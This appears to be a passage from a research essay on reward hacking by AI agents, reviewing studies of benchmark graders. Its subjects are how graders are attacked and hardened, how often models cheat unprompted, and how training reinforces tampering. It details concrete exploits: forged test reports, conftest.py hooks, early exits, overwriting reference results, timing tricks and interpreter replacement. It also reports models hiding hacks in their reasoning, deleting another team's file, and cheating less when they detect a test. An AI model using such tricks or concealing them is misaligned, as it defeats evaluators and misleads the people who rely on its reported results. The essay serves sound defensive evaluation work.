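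By contrast, *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 open-ended engineering tasks, uses a language model as the grader. The model reads the transcript of the agent's work, inspects and runs the code, and decides whether the work meets each written criterion. It uses test results only as evidence, so a forged pass doesn't settle the verdict. Because the model works in the container that the agent used, the benchmark stops leftover processes, copies in the criteria only after the agent has finished, checks that the grading program is the original, and takes the verdict from that program's own output.

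This grader could detect that a library relies on pandas to do its work or that a submission has replaced the adapter. But it makes a judgment, which a submission might sway, whereas SplitBench makes a fixed comparison. Heiner and colleagues found that three candidate models agreed with a software engineer on 85 to 86% of criteria, about as often as a second engineer did. When the three models were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. The model that grades the public leaderboard was not one of the three. Agreement about the quality of ordinary work also doesn't show whether the grader would resist a submission written to mislead it.

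## Attacking a hardened grader to find what still passes

A designer can use a directed attack to test whether a grader resists submissions written to mislead it. The designer gives a capable agent a task and asks it to earn the full score without doing the work. Any success proves that the grader can be fooled, but a failure proves much less, because another attacker might succeed with more attempts or by reading the grading code.

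The designer also has to check how each attempt passed, since an agent told to cheat sometimes does the task instead. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three models attack 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the grading code. The models passed 4,848 times, but a model judge classified only 75% of these passes as hacks.

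A single successful attack rarely reveals all of a task's weaknesses. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset built from the same 1,860 tasks, drew on more than 40,000 attempts and confirmed weaknesses in 331 of the tasks. One task asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Attackers passed it in three ways, and fixing any one weakness would have left the other two. Some installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process with the right name, and some replaced the program that reports the resolutions.

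Directed attacks measure what an agent can do on request. Separate experiments are needed to measure how often agents cheat under ordinary instructions.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, published in May 2026, to find a benchmark's weaknesses before it goes into use. They reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes.

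| Class of flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests beside a configuration file that the agent can add |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena, a network-management benchmark, publishes 5,000 questions together with their answers |
| The grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench does this with answers to database tasks |
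| The agent's text can sway a model judge | WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, inserts the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking it off |
| Loose text matching | WebArena accepts some long answers that merely contain the right one |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, does not treat a crash during scoring as a failure |
| Trust in output the agent could have written | FrontierSWE, a set of long software projects, reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
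| Unnecessary permissions | AgentBench gives one container control over the host machine's Docker service |

BenchJack directs an ordinary coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark computes its scores and where the evaluated agent's output enters the grader. It then searches the code for each class of flaw, with help from standard code scanners, and lists the affected tasks. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it to see from the score whether the suspected flaw is real, and revises it to reach as many tasks as possible. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point, can't alter the benchmark beforehand, and may use only the information and actions available to an agent under evaluation.

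The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws, but this count is a poor measure of how exposed the benchmarks are. Most flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to ruin the scores. Few of the 219 flaws involve a shared environment, but that flaw or misplaced trust in the agent's output was a main cause of the winning exploit on six of the ten benchmarks.

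Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack ran a new audit of the repaired benchmarks, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Replaying only the original exploits would therefore have made the repairs look more successful than they were.

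Wang and colleagues alternated attack and repair for three rounds on these four benchmarks. They describe the initial share of hackable tasks as near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at about a third. The share fell below 10% on each, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, where BenchJack found no further exploits, though some may still exist.

### Why the other benchmarks needed redesign

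On most of the remaining benchmarks, grading happens in an environment the agent controls, so the agent could tamper with each repair too. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the repair put secret random markers around the test output so the grader could recognise the genuine report. The new exploit replaced the program that runs the test script, so its forged report appeared between the genuine markers. The exploit passed 228 of 241 tasks.

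Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a repair holds is who produces the data the grader reads. Repairs tended to hold where that data came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. Among the software benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro came closest to this separation. Its repaired version reads the test logs outside the container, mounts the working files read-only and blocks the network. The next exploit against it still passed 171 of 731 tasks, all in three Python projects whose test logs it could forge.

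The repair to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the exploit still won 74 of the 75 competitions. The test questions came from public data that included the labels, so the agent could match each question to its answer. Moving the grader can't fix this. The designer would need test data that nobody can trace to a public source.

### Separating the grader first, then repairing it

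Zeng and colleagues first separate the verifier from the agent. Their system runs the task's official solution, records which files it changes, and uses them to list the files the verifier will receive. This first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working folder, so tampered files can still reach the verifier along with the agent's work.

A relatively weak model then alternates between attacker and fixer. Most tasks use GPT-5.6-Luna, and graphics processor tasks use GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker can read the grading code and the file list, and gets three attempts per round. The fixer sees the successful attack and may change the tests, the task's environment or the file list. A repair takes effect only if the stored honest solutions still pass, a fresh agent can still solve the task from the instructions alone, and a reviewing model finds that the repair preserves the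 task. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds. On Terminal-Bench, the recorded model costs averaged $1.45 per task.

Three stronger models then attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They had either no extra knowledge, descriptions of eight published exploits, or the grading code and file list, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table gives the percentage of attempts that earned full reward through a hack.

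| Attacker | Extra knowledge | Original grader | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Grading code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | None | 43.5 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Published exploits | 88.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Grading code | 82.4 | 89.9 | 49.3 |
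| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 23.2 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published exploits | 23.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grading code | 83.3 | 78.4 | 40.2 |

The published exploits all tamper with tools that the grader uses, and separating the grader from the agent defeats most of them. After separation, attackers who were given descriptions of these exploits did worse than attackers given no hints, presumably because they spent their attempts on exploits that no longer worked. A designer who tests an isolated grader only against known exploits will therefore overestimate its security.

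Separation made little difference to attackers who could read the grading code. Opus 5's success rate fell by about three percentage points, and Sol's rose by more than seven. Only the repairs substantially lowered these rates.

### What the 63% means

The residual success rate of 63% is correct, but it counts attempts by Opus 5 with the grading code in view. Counted by task, Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 71.6%, or 73 of the 102 tasks. If every attempt had independently had a 63.1% chance, almost every task would have fallen within three attempts:

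```
1 − (1 − 0.631)³ ≈ 0.95
```

The successful attacks were concentrated in 73 tasks, where about 88% of attempts worked. All three attempts failed on each of the other 29 tasks. The average success rate therefore combines tasks that were still easy to exploit with tasks that this attacker couldn't break.

Terminal-Bench also gave the most favourable of the three results for Opus 5 with the grading code. After repair, the same attacker succeeded in 74.2% of attempts on 155 automatically generated terminal tasks from the SETA collection, compared with 35.1% without extra knowledge. On 53 tasks from KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts, compared with none without extra knowledge. A claim about how secure a grader is therefore means little unless it includes what the attacker knew.

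These rates don't measure how common weak graders are, because Zeng and colleagues chose Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. GPT-5.6-Sol was one of the attackers and also judged which successes were hacks.

### What made the repairs work

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and had Opus 5 attack each resulting version. When Opus 5 knew the published exploits, its attacks succeeded 82.0% of the time against the repairs without separation, compared with 5.2% against the full method. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that repairs can't make up for a shared environment.

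The other results in this comparison are for attacks made with the grading code visible. Under those attacks, the full method left a rate of 63.1%. The rate was 91.2% when the attacker inside the repair loop could not read the grading code, and 86.6% when the fixer could not change the list of submitted files. A designer who wants to find weaknesses should therefore give the attacker in the repair loop more knowledge than a real agent would have.

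Removing all the checks on repairs lowered the rate to 57.5%, partly because the grader rejected more legitimate work. Honest agents' success fell to 71.2%, compared with 91.2% under the full method.

Most of the benefit arrived early. The first two rounds cut Opus 5's success from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the next thirteen brought it down to 63.1%. The loop can also stop too soon, as happened on a KernelBench task that asks for a faster way to average a large array. The attacks came in this order, each after a repair had closed the one before:

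1. The submission overwrote the stored correct results with zeros and returned zeros.
2. It read the stored results and returned them as its own.
3. It altered the reference program that computes the correct results.
4. It returned correct results during the accuracy check and zeros during the timed runs.
5. It computed the result once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input.

After the fifth repair, three attacks failed and the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the calculation to the CPU while the grader's timer measured only the GPU.

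### What agents do without orders to attack

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, multi-step tasks such as searching logs and cleaning data. The instructions said nothing about cheating or monitoring. In the ordinary setting, information useful for grading was stored near the task files, as it is in many public benchmarks. The hardened setting removed that information, protected the grading files, varied the intermediate outputs and verified each step.

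The exploit rate was 6.5% in the ordinary setting and 0.8% in the hardened one. The task success rate hardly changed, at 83.2% and 82.8%. When only one of the four measures was used, the exploit rate was between 3.8% and 5.2%, so no single measure accounts for the full drop.

These rates count logged exploit events, whether or not they earned a reward. In one run, o3 found a folder of precomputed answers and copied them instead of searching a 50 MB log. The hardened setting removes that folder, so agents can't trigger this event there. Part of the fall from 6.5% to 0.8% would therefore occur even if agents were just as inclined to cheat.

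The exploit rate also depended on how hard the tasks were to solve honestly. All 13 models had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks, even though the available exploits were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 triggered no exploit events on the standard versions but triggered them in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. These two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across models is statistically significant.

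The more recent *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) deliberately put a folder containing the official solution and the tests into the agent's container on each of 89 tasks. A monitor recorded every access to these files, so the count of accesses didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which applied it to text-based games.

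The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent opened the planted files. In the second column, the instructions warned that the environment might have a weakness and told the agent to avoid it. In the third, they told the agent not to read the folder.

| Model | No added instruction | General warning | Specific ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
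| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew about a specific weakness could remove it. The warning roughly halved the rate for four models, but Gemini opened the files more often. Specific bans worked better, though GLM-5.2 ran the solution script under one of them, then reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but not running them.

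The figures in the first column need careful interpretation because an agent that opens the files without being told not to may not be breaking a rule. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's README as a sign that agents should stay out, but its text only explains what the folder contains. In one run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read a test file containing the solution and offered to redo the task without it.

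Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the monitor misses every exploit that doesn't touch the planted files. But the rates come from tasks where the answers were left accessible, and a well-isolated grader removes that access.

How often a model cheats unprompted varies widely between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The models did so on 78 to 100% of tasks. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, none of them cheated more than 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

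Leaked answers are also a problem in ordinary use. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the loophole agents exploit most often is finding solutions on the internet. The benchmark now gives such runs a score of zero.

### Sorting the successes that survive

If isolation converts one kind of tampering into another, attacks on isolated graders should succeed by different means than attacks on shared ones. BenchJack's results after one round of repairs allow a rough comparison. Here an exploit counts as a changed function if it replaces or alters a grading program, and as a false input if it forges the results that such a program reports.

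| What the surviving exploit relied on | Benchmarks, with the share of tasks still hackable |
|---|---|
| Changed function | Terminal-Bench 95%, SkillsBench 90%, NetArena 69%, AgentBench 15% |
| False inputs | FrontierSWE 100%, SWE-bench Verified 80%, SWE-bench Pro 23% |
| Weak tests | OSWorld 8%, WebArena 6% |
| Leaked answers | MLE-bench 99% |

The surviving exploits in the first row altered software that the grader shared with the agent. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where a program outside the container reads the results, the exploits mostly forged those results. On WebArena, an answer containing every number up to 999 satisfied some of the tests. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible. The right response is to say so, which an agent can do without investigating.

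This pattern fits the conversion claim, but ten benchmarks that differ in many other ways can't establish it. BenchJack also looks for one exploit that works on as many tasks as possible, so it tends to miss weak tests that affect a single task. Some labels depend on what counts as part of the reward function. If it includes only the program that reads the finished results, every benchmark in the first row except NetArena moves to the second. FrontierSWE and SWE-bench Pro are mixed cases because the exploit also replaced an interpreter on some of their tasks.

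Zeng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it compares attacks on the same tasks before and after separation. Separation blocked most of the published attacks on the grader's tools, yet Opus 5 with the grading code still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts. Separation therefore hardly reduced an informed attacker's success rate, although the remaining successes had to come through the submitted files or faults in the checks. Without extra knowledge, Opus 5's success rate fell from 69.9% to 30.1%, so separation did prevent many hacks that the attacker failed to replace.

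The new route may be weak tests rather than false inputs. When Houlamy and colleagues had an attacker test SplitBench, which also moves the comparison outside, most of the successes came through weak tests that were already in the original benchmarks. Isolation made those tests matter more by removing easier routes. "Conversion" therefore fairly describes how attackers' choices change, but it is misleading if it suggests that isolation itself produces new faults.

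Repairs can also push attackers back towards tampering. In 11 SETA attack histories that Zeng and colleagues inspected, early attacks satisfied shallow checks with fabricated reports and empty files. Some repairs made the grader run the submitted program, which gave that program a chance to attack the grader. Later submissions obtained answers by calling the grader's own answer function, or changed the grading function by replacing the grader's interpreter or taking over a cleanup command.

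The published data don't show how common each kind is after separation. Zeng and colleagues describe individual cases but don't count their successful attacks by kind. Thaman doesn't break down the exploit categories by setting, so the remaining 0.8% could be the same kinds of exploit as before or different ones. Roth and colleagues planted only leaked answers. Even a full count would depend on how borderline cases were classified. The KernelBench submission that moved its work to the main processor supplied a false input if the grader was supposed to receive the total running time, but if it was supposed to receive only the time on the graphics processor, the reading was accurate and the test was weak.

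## Training a model against a grader it cannot alter

Unlike a fixed model that makes repeated attempts against a finished grader, a model in training changes after every round of scores, so any trick that passes becomes more common. Sealing the grader does not make the model a current-reward-function agent, even though training uses only one reward function. Such an agent is a planner that scores predicted states before it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model acts first, the grader scores the result, and a training program then adjusts the model.

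### What a training update does with a score

One of the simplest training rules is REINFORCE, which compares the reward for an attempt with a baseline, usually a recent average:

```
change in the model  ∝  (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes

the attempt's actions likelier)
```

Training makes attempts that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. The reward in this formula is the number the grader returned, including the effect of any changes the agent made to the grader. If an agent edits a test file and the edit raises its score, the update reinforces the edit. Training therefore follows the standard agent's sum, R(S_t; Θ_t), rather than the current-reward-function agent's R(S_t; Θ_k). Freezing the grader doesn't change the training rule, so if the freeze fails, training will reinforce any tampering that raises the score.

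The rule also works on a model that does not know what the grader rewards. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model (a model that scores outputs) to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. Training made these mentions more common, and OpenAI then used outputs containing them to fine-tune further models. Nobody had tampered with the reward model, and the models did not need to plan anything to develop the habit.

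The toy calculation for the fresh environment shows what isolation does under such a rule. Honest work had an expected score of 0.60, forging the results 1.00 and editing the grader 0.00. Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training multiplies the probability of every action by e^(0.1 × expected score) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After n rounds,

```
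odds of A against B = starting odds × e^(0.1 × n × (score of A − score of B))
```

A model that starts with one forgery for every 90 honest attempts forges as often as it works honestly after about 113 rounds, and about 33 times as often after 200. Over the first 113 rounds, the odds of editing the grader instead of working fall to about a thousandth of their starting value. Honest work with a pointless edit to the local tests scores the same as honest work alone, so the ratio between the two stays constant.

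Isolating the grader keeps training from favouring attempts to change it. But training doesn't remove attempts that don't lower the score, and it can still reinforce false inputs to the grader and shortcuts when they score well.

Another difference is that a planner with a good enough model of the grader could find a forgery it had never tried. In the formula for trained models, a forgery with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however much reward it would get. A flawed grader may therefore look sound through a whole training run and fail with another model whose starting probability of producing the forgery is above zero.

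### Goals that earn the same score

The formula treats each action separately, but a neural network doesn't store them that way, so reinforcing one action can change others. The model may learn a narrow habit from a reward, or something closer to a goal.

Suppose that only honest work scores well on a sealed grader. Training then equally reinforces a model that tries to do what the user wants, one that tries to make tests pass, and one that tries to get a high score by any means. The three would behave differently if someone later left the grader open, but they can't be distinguished by their scores in sealed training. The theory of current-reward-function agents doesn't address which of them training produces. A model that understands what the user wants may still cheat. METR found that the models it caught cheating knew their behaviour went against users' intentions, and disavowed such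 strategies when asked.

Rewarding an exploit makes the model more likely to repeat that sequence of actions. The greater worry is that it may also make the model more likely to exploit other graders by quite different means. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* set out to test this, and found that training on minor hacks carried over to more serious ones.

How readily reward hacking spreads from one problem to another seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement learning to produce hacking, and they suspect that hacking tends not to spread between problems in Qwen 3 models. In their fine-tuning experiments, it spread much more readily in the GPT-OSS family.

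In *training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Anthropic tried a larger version, training an Opus-class model on many production environments that were vulnerable to reward hacks. The setup stood in for a real training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect hacks. The model learned to hack, and Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that more serious misalignment followed. An exploitable flaw in a training grader can therefore worsen a model's behavior beyond the tasks the grader scores.

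### Coding models trained on a test runner they could fool

The clearest evidence about training on false inputs comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied three familiar tricks: the early exit, the object that equals everything and the conftest.py hook. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of that work, reinforcement learning on coding tasks elicited hacks based on what the model already knew about the testing environment. MacDiarmid and colleagues also saw misaligned reasoning followed by final responses that looked safe.

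Hu and colleagues repeated the design with four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, training them for 500 steps on 1,461 hard contest problems. The reward included the pytest result and a bonus for laying out the reasoning in the required format. The researchers ran one version whose instructions described the tricks and another whose instructions didn't mention reward hacking. For the second version, they first trained the models on synthetic documents containing facts about the testing environment. This resembles how a model might pick up such knowledge from ordinary technical documentation.

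Hacking also emerged in all four models in the second version, but the methods differed. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exited early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file. Under the narrow description of the reward function, these hacks are all false inputs, and training reinforced them, as the toy calculation predicts.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if the code contained one of the tricks, passed pytest and failed their strict second grader, which doesn't run pytest. The presence of a trick wouldn't be enough, because it might never run or the solution might be correct anyway. A failure on the strict grader could also have other causes.

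Some submissions passed the strict grader, but for the Qwen models those passes came mainly from hard-coded test answers. The strict grader removed the false inputs but still accepted specification gaming.

Hu and colleagues used the strict grader only for auditing, so the study doesn't show what these models would have learned if that grader had determined their reward. By the reasoning above, the three tricks would have earned nothing, and the hard-coded answers would have earned more than honest failure. A team that replaced the leaky grader with the strict one should expect more hard-coded answers.

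Reading the models' reasoning would have been a poor substitute for a better grader. A model judge examined the reasoning behind each confirmed hack and found that it left out the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and nearly all cases for Gemma and Llama. Nothing in the reward encouraged concealment. In the version with explicit instructions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify the tricks as hacks after training, but described its own use of them as a way to *prevent* reward hacking.

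### Cheats that spread without a reward

Hu and colleagues then gave other models, which had not been trained on the tricks, code that the trained models had written for different tasks. All of this code had passed pytest. When given ten of the Qwen model's examples that used configuration files, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted confirmed hacks 84.9% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Early exits spread less, perhaps because a bare exit command looks more out of place than a configuration file, which resembles reusable test setup.

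The spread depends on what the grader lets through. Let x be the small share of hacks among the passing submissions, k the number of examples each coder sees, θ the chance that a coder adopts the hack when one example contains it, and u its chance of solving the task without such examples. About kx of the coders see a hack, so the next coder's passing submissions contain a share of roughly

```
next x ≈ (k × θ / u) × x
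```

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the share of hacks is multiplied by about 1.7 at each step if u is 0.3, and by about 0.6 if u is 0.8. This fits the experiments, in which genuine solutions usually diluted the hacks, but hacks persisted in several chains on hard tasks after the original model had left. A team that shared only submissions passing the strict grader would keep confirmed hacks out of the pool, since by definition they fail that grader.

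Rejecting a cheat while leaving it visible works less well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Even if a sound grader withholds the reward for a false input, other agents on the team can still copy the rejected submission.

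### When a model's own grade sets its reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) isolates the effect of the reward itself with an experiment on simpler tasks. The paper first gives a formal condition under which manipulating the observation is always a better choice for the agent than acting honestly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in every state the agent has some action that makes the observed reward 1 whatever the true state of the task, while honest actions bring an expected reward of at most r, which is below 1.

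The proof compares two totals. With a discount factor γ, manipulating at every step earns 1/(1 − γ), the largest total possible, as in the chess example. Taking one honest action and then behaving as well as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

```
1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r > 0
```

The result holds for any discount factor, but it describes an optimal agent, so whether a trained model behaves the same way has to be tested. The argument also assumes that the agent can take the manipulating action, which isolating the grader can prevent.

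Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They used three arrangements:

- In *Control*, an outside measure of accuracy sets the reward and the model gives itself no grade.
- In *Honest*, the model grades its own answer, but the outside measure still sets the reward.
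- In *Selfgrade*, the model's own grade is the reward.

The last two use the same instructions, so the difference between them comes from whether the grade counts. In *Selfgrade*, the reward function (return the grade) stays fixed and the model chooses the input, so this is a minimal form of reward-input tampering.

On summaries, Llama's reward in *Selfgrade* rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in *Control*. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so learning to tamper didn't always keep a model from learning the task.

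Inflation on summaries was still about 0.55 in *Honest*, where a high grade earned nothing. Africa and Ting attribute this to overconfidence the model already had. Some of it may be an artefact of the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference summary and so gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words. Either way, the result resembles the pointless edits to local test files. Cutting the link to the reward removed the pressure to inflate grades but left inflation that had other causes. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in *Honest* was near zero or negative.

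The experiment used two small models and a form of tampering that needs no skill. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when those grades don't set its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

### Agents whose task is to edit their own harness

Isolation works only if a designer can separate what the agent may change from what scores it. This is harder with self-improving agents. Such an agent repeatedly edits its own harness, the program around a language model that manages its tools, memory and sequence of steps. A loop runs each edited version on test tasks, scores it and keeps the better ones. The harness can include the code that runs, scores and records those tests.

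*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which two lines, among many harmless edits, overwrite the computed accuracy with 1.0 before it is saved. The loop would keep this version because of its score, and later versions would inherit the two lines. The loop makes no training update, but selection has the same effect, and here it favours a change to the reward function as well as false inputs.

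Their classification first sorts edits by the stage of the loop where they do damage: running a version, evaluating it, selecting it, recording the result, or passing material to later versions. It then sorts them by which of seven obligations they break, such as the requirement that a record match the event it describes. The overwritten accuracy is a recording fault, since the evaluation itself was correct.

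To test whether models can detect such edits, Wang, Zhang and Shao had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. The two edits in each pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Claude Opus 5 told them apart with 90.4% accuracy and GPT-5.6 Luna with 89.6%. The whole test cost $97 with Opus and $3 with Luna. When the models had to find the bad lines themselves, Luna caught 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of their harmless counterparts.

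Luna then audited published runs of five self-improving systems. The share of iterations with at least one finding ranged from 18.3% for AFlow to 84.6% for ADAS, and the findings often persisted in the best agent's ancestry. The definition of a finding ignores intent and doesn't require that the edit helped the agent, so an ordinary record-keeping bug can count, and these shares don't measure deliberate cheating. False alarms also accumulate within an iteration. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and Luna had a 6.3% chance of flagging each, it would flag at least one in about 48% of such iterations. But Luna also missed a quarter of the inserted faults.

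The theory suggests an unusually practical remedy here, which is to score each proposed harness with the evaluator from before the change, and to keep that evaluator, the selection rule and the records outside the agent's reach. An edit that raised all future scores would then gain no advantage in its own evaluation, which is the central idea of current-reward-function optimization. But the old evaluator would have to run the new harness and read its reports, so a harness that reported false results could still be selected.

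### The low cheating rates of December 2026

In early December 2026, several outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered the news, and its description included the question of whether this was the end of reward hacking. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which, according to Faisal, also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

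The test gives each agent 25 ordinary tasks in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
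| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real, but they don't consistently follow release dates. For example, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November, cheated more often than the older Opus 5.

Cheating here includes more than deceiving a grader. Faisal reports that in one scenario an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that all five models in a set of British government cyber tests had cheated and that most wouldn't admit it. The figures here can't be compared with that result, because a model that cheats in 1% of runs can still cheat somewhere in a long series of tests.

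Better graders in training might explain the gap between models, but better graders in the test can't, because every model faced the same scenarios. In its study of a deliberately hackable training run, Anthropic mentions significant effort to prevent and detect reward hacking in its normal runs, and a model that gets less reward for cheating in training should cheat less afterwards. But Gray Swan measures finished models and can't see how their developers trained them.

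The gap does show that the models behave differently on these tasks. It is harder to tell whether they have become less inclined to cheat in general, because they may also have become better at noticing tests. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private to keep them out of training data, but a model could still recognise that a scenario looks artificial.

A small experiment suggests that this matters for at least one of the models near the top. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). Across a set of such environments, Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% and Opus 5.5 about 30%,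 although the two tied on Gray Swan's test.

The experiment took a couple of days and tested the added line in one environment, and its author calls the results very tentative. The author also ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with a flawed grader and a target that was hard to reach. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured, and tuned its solution to the evaluation data.

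## Protecting the information the grader receives

A coding agent that forges a test report earns reward even if it cannot alter the program that reads the report. Everitt and colleagues model input tampering with O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t), where Θ^O_t is the relationship between the features that matter for the task and the observation that the reward function receives. Forging the report changes Θ^O_t. Their Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to make such a change. In a variant of the grid with rocks and diamonds, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, and it earns the most reward by covering its whole view with them and then walking to the goal area.

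The agent and the reward function share a camera here, so any picture placed in front of it also hides something the agent may need to see. Everitt and colleagues point out that this discourages tampering, but not when the agent and the reward function use different observations. A coding agent and its grader do use different observations. The grader reads the agent's log after the agent has stopped, so the agent loses no information by falsifying it.

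### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function based on every action and observation so far is harder to fool than one based only on the latest observation. Claim 7 is that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The history shows whether the agent has followed that policy, and the function gives reward only while it has. On the grid, it would reward one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. An agent that went to fetch a fake diamond would already have left the rewarded route.

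For the median task, such a function would compare the agent's commands with one recorded solution and reject every other working solution. Everitt and colleagues concede that a designer who knows the policy could usually just implement it. A useful history-based grader would have to recognise good work that differs from the recorded solution, so its designer would still face the original grading problem, though with more evidence to grade from.

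The grader's evidence has to include a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot modify. An evaluation program that runs outside the sandbox and relays the agent's commands can keep this record. The record is reliable for the commands but not for their output, which comes from a machine the agent may have altered. It also has to continue after the agent stops, because the walking-robot submission rewrote the grader's file only during grading.

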